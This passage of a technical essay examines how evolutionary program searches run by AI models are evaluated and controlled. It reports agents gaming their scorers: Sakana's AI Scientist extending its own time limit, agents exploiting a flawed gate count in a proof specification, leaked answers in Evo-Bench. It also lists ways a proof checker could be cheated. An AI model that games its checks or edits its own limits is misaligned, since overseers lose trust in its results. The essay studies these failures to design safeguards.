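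Vesper separates its agents' files to speed up the search, not to limit what the agents can change. Each agent gets its own copy of the project, so four can work at once without overwriting one another's files, which made the searches 3.2 to 3.9 times faster. An agent can still change anything in its copy. Peng and colleagues restrict which files their agents' tools can open but don't use an operating-system sandbox, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

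Limiting the number of proposals and the search time restricts selection pressure, which makes the search less likely to find a rare exploit. The limit doesn't help much if exploits are common, as they were with Vesper's larger model. Like a quantilizer, it also applies to exploits and discoveries alike, so it may end a run before the search finds anything useful.

Counting proposals is less informative when an agent may have tried dozens of programs before making each one, so the agent's sessions need limits too. Those limits have to be kept where the agent can't edit them, since Sakana's AI Scientist extended its own time limit.

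The mathematicians in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* used short runs to find problems early. Eleven of them started more than 2,300 experiments in three months, about 200 each, and many were quick trials that they stopped, corrected and restarted. They ran multi-day searches later, when they had a better idea of how AlphaEvolve's results might miss their goal.

Recording every program's ancestry lets people find the first program that used a loophole and delete its descendants, though it doesn't prevent exploits. The record is less complete when agents exchange ideas. Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*, traced the improvements made by several teams of agents and attributed 61% to ideas from within a team, 15% to a shared wiki and 24% to scheduled discussions between teams. They add that credit is often hard to separate.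 An ancestry record also omits what an agent tried before submitting its code, so a search with agents needs full transcripts too.

### Who reads the result

Reading the final program can reveal problems that no test covers. Cheng and colleagues readily understood all the programs from their ten tasks, which averaged 262 to 458 lines depending on the search system. AlphaEvolve's programs in mathematics can exceed 1,000 lines, and the mathematicians mostly judged them by the constructions they produced, pictures of those constructions, and summaries written by a model. That is reasonable when the construction is the product and someone can check it separately, but it would be a poor way to approve code that a company intends to run.

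Long programs are also more likely to contain mistakes. In a network task, GPT-5's long programs had memory errors that were absent from Gemini's shorter ones, and Cheng and colleagues recommend filtering out very long programs. When reading isn't enough, people can experiment. Patel and Patel removed the components of their best evolved formula one at a time and found after five tests that one was doing harm. Fixing it improved all three of their measures.

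Models can do some of the reviewing. AlphaEvolve's web interface has a critique agent that checks an evaluator for common loopholes before a run starts. The agent catches many loopholes, but exploits during the run were still common. One user said the search was often "cheating" when they thought it was doing well.

Vesper's reviewer works during the run. Ishibashi and colleagues ran each version of their circle-packing search with and without it, on the same token budget:

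| Model | Could query the database | Programs, without → with reviewer | Best valid score, without → with reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 452 → 338 | 2.63599 → 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 742 → 568 | 2.63599 → 2.63110 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | No | 110 → 101 | 2.63586 → 2.62721 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | Yes | 90 → 87 | 2.63598 → 2.61232 |

The reviewer never improved the best valid score, because the cutoff at 3 was enough to remove the exploits that would otherwise have won. Searches with the smaller model scored worse when they used the reviewer. Ishibashi and colleagues attribute this to the tokens the reviewer used, but it reduced the number of programs by only 3–8%, and with two runs per version the difference may be due to chance. A reviewer makes more sense for tasks where nobody can calculate in advance which scores are impossible.

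*Evo-Bench* (2026) tests how well models improve the code around an AI agent. The models can see the expected answers and their scores, because they need both to diagnose failures. After the run, a second model reads each transcript in full, because searching transcripts for suspicious patterns was unreliable. It looks for leaked answers, for online searches for the benchmark's answers, and for attempts to hide either. The researchers set the scores of affected trials to zero and corrected one model's published result.

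Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. For programs, one kind of evaluator does much of this validation.

### Proof checkers as evaluators

When the evaluator is a proof checker, the model has to submit a program together with a proof that the program meets a formal *specification*, and the checker verifies each step of the proof. Such a proof can cover every case, not just the ones someone tested.

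Shirobokov and colleagues used this method to search for programs for quantum computers. Today's computers can't simulate most of these programs, and no existing quantum computer is large enough to run them, so an ordinary evaluator can't score them by running them. The researchers wrote each specification in Lean, stating what the program must do and how to count the resources it uses, and left blanks for the program, its resource count and the proofs. Teams of agents running on Gemini 4 filled in the blanks.

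The agents tried to reduce the number of *qubits*, the quantum computer's units of memory, multiplied by the number of *T gates*, a particularly resource-intensive operation. For one simulation relevant to fusion energy, they cut this product by a factor of 11.8 compared with the best earlier design. In another task, computing the arcsine function, they first searched among designs that an ordinary computer can test in seconds. They then used proofs to search beyond these designs and lowered the product by another 11%.

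Agents can try to cheat a proof checker too. They might weaken the statement they have to prove, change a definition it relies on, or add an axiom that simply asserts the conclusion. A separate verifier therefore checks every submission in a clean sandbox, against a copy of the specification that the agents can't edit. It accepts a solution only if three things hold:

1. The statements, and all the definitions they depend on, match the original.
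2. The proofs use only Lean's standard axioms and leave no blanks.
3. The proved cost is the cost the agents claim.

People then have to review only the specification, however many programs the agents write. They still need to review it carefully, because a program can meet a specification that is wrong. In some cases the agents exploited the way a specification counted *Toffoli gates*, a common building block of quantum programs, and improved their official score without improving the design. The researchers and agent teams had to correct the specification. A specification can also demand too much. One required a molecular simulation to be correct even for physically impossible starting states, which ruled out any design that saved work by ignoring those states.

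With a proof checker, a longer search does not make it more likely that a program violating the specification will be selected. But it still has more chances to find a gap in the specification, and a program that exploits such a gap will still come with a valid proof.

*Formally verified harness for Shor's order finding algorithm with O(n^(2+ε)) gate cost* (Suresh, Courtney and colleagues, 2026) combines a proof checker with tight limits on what can be submitted. Shor's algorithm factors large numbers on a quantum computer. People or AI agents can submit only a *policy*, which specifies how to break the algorithm's large multiplications into smaller ones. A policy has to satisfy a few conditions, for example that no step discards information and that every register returns to its initial value. The researchers proved that any policy satisfying these conditions gives a correct program.

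The proof doesn't show that a policy is the best one. The researchers estimate that certifying the best known design for 2,048-bit numbers as optimal would take 3.2 × 10⁵¹ hours of processor time. They also worry that automated research may produce correct results faster than people can understand them, and they structured the submissions partly so that researchers can compare and explain them.

### What the arrangement guarantees

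An ordinary outer loop is short enough to read, its objective is a number calculated by code that someone wrote, and stopping the process stops the search. Few other ways of using a capable model have all three properties. However, they apply only to the loop, not to an evolved program that someone has already deployed or to an evaluator whose result depends on another model's judgment.

The loop also works equally well for any objective, harmful or not. Suresh and colleagues point out that more efficient factoring matters for the security of widely used encryption. Their proof checker would certify a better policy whether its author wanted to assess that threat or to carry it out. Likewise, the prompts that Rainbow Teaming finds can be used to fix a chatbot or to attack it. The model is the only part of the loop that could refuse a harmful task, and it may not have enough information to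 identify the task, as in FunSearch. Whoever controls access to the model and the computers therefore has to provide most of the protection against misuse.

Selection doesn't remove properties that the evaluator doesn't measure, and evolution can make them more common. Suppose 1% of the model's edits add an unwanted behavior that doesn't affect the score. An independently sampled program has a 1% chance of containing it, while a program produced by 15 successive edits has a 14% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁵) if no later edit removes it. At a rate of 10% per edit, the chance after 15 edits is 79%. This can happen without the model planning across calls, because the database preserves what each call adds.

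The method is also limited to tasks that code can score. Cheng and colleagues find that it works best when the change is confined to a small part of a system and evaluation is reliable and takes few resources. Code cannot check some properties in every case, such as whether two database queries always give the same result. For a legal argument or a policy proposal, the score would have to come from people or from another model, and the search would exploit whatever persuades them.

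Within these limits, the user has to trust the model's goals much less than those of an autonomous agent. A user doesn't have to believe the model's explanation of its program, because the evaluator tests the program. In the factoring challenge, a model that wanted its user to fail could waste the budget or withhold a good design, but it couldn't get an incorrect design accepted unless it found an error in the checker or the specification. With ordinary tests and unrestricted code, the user has to trust the model a little more, because it could add harmful behavior that the tests don't cover. The user can reduce this need for trust by reading the program.

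If an agent can inspect the evaluator, the user has to trust it not to exploit any flaws. The user can remove much of this risk by hiding the scoring code and judging the result in a separate sandbox, as long as the agent can work without the hidden information.

Training the model during the search also makes its tendencies matter again, because any exploits it learns stay in the weights. An evaluator that is good enough for one search may therefore be too weak for training. Restoring the earlier weights after each search would remove the exploits, but also what the model had learned about writing better programs.

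The length of the output matters for a similar reason. A one-line scheduling formula has no room for hidden behavior, but a program of several thousand lines has plenty, and people will probably read a model's summary instead of the code. A machine-checked proof can safely be long because people need to read only the specification. But the proof covers only the properties in the specification, so the user still relies on the model for everything else in a long program.
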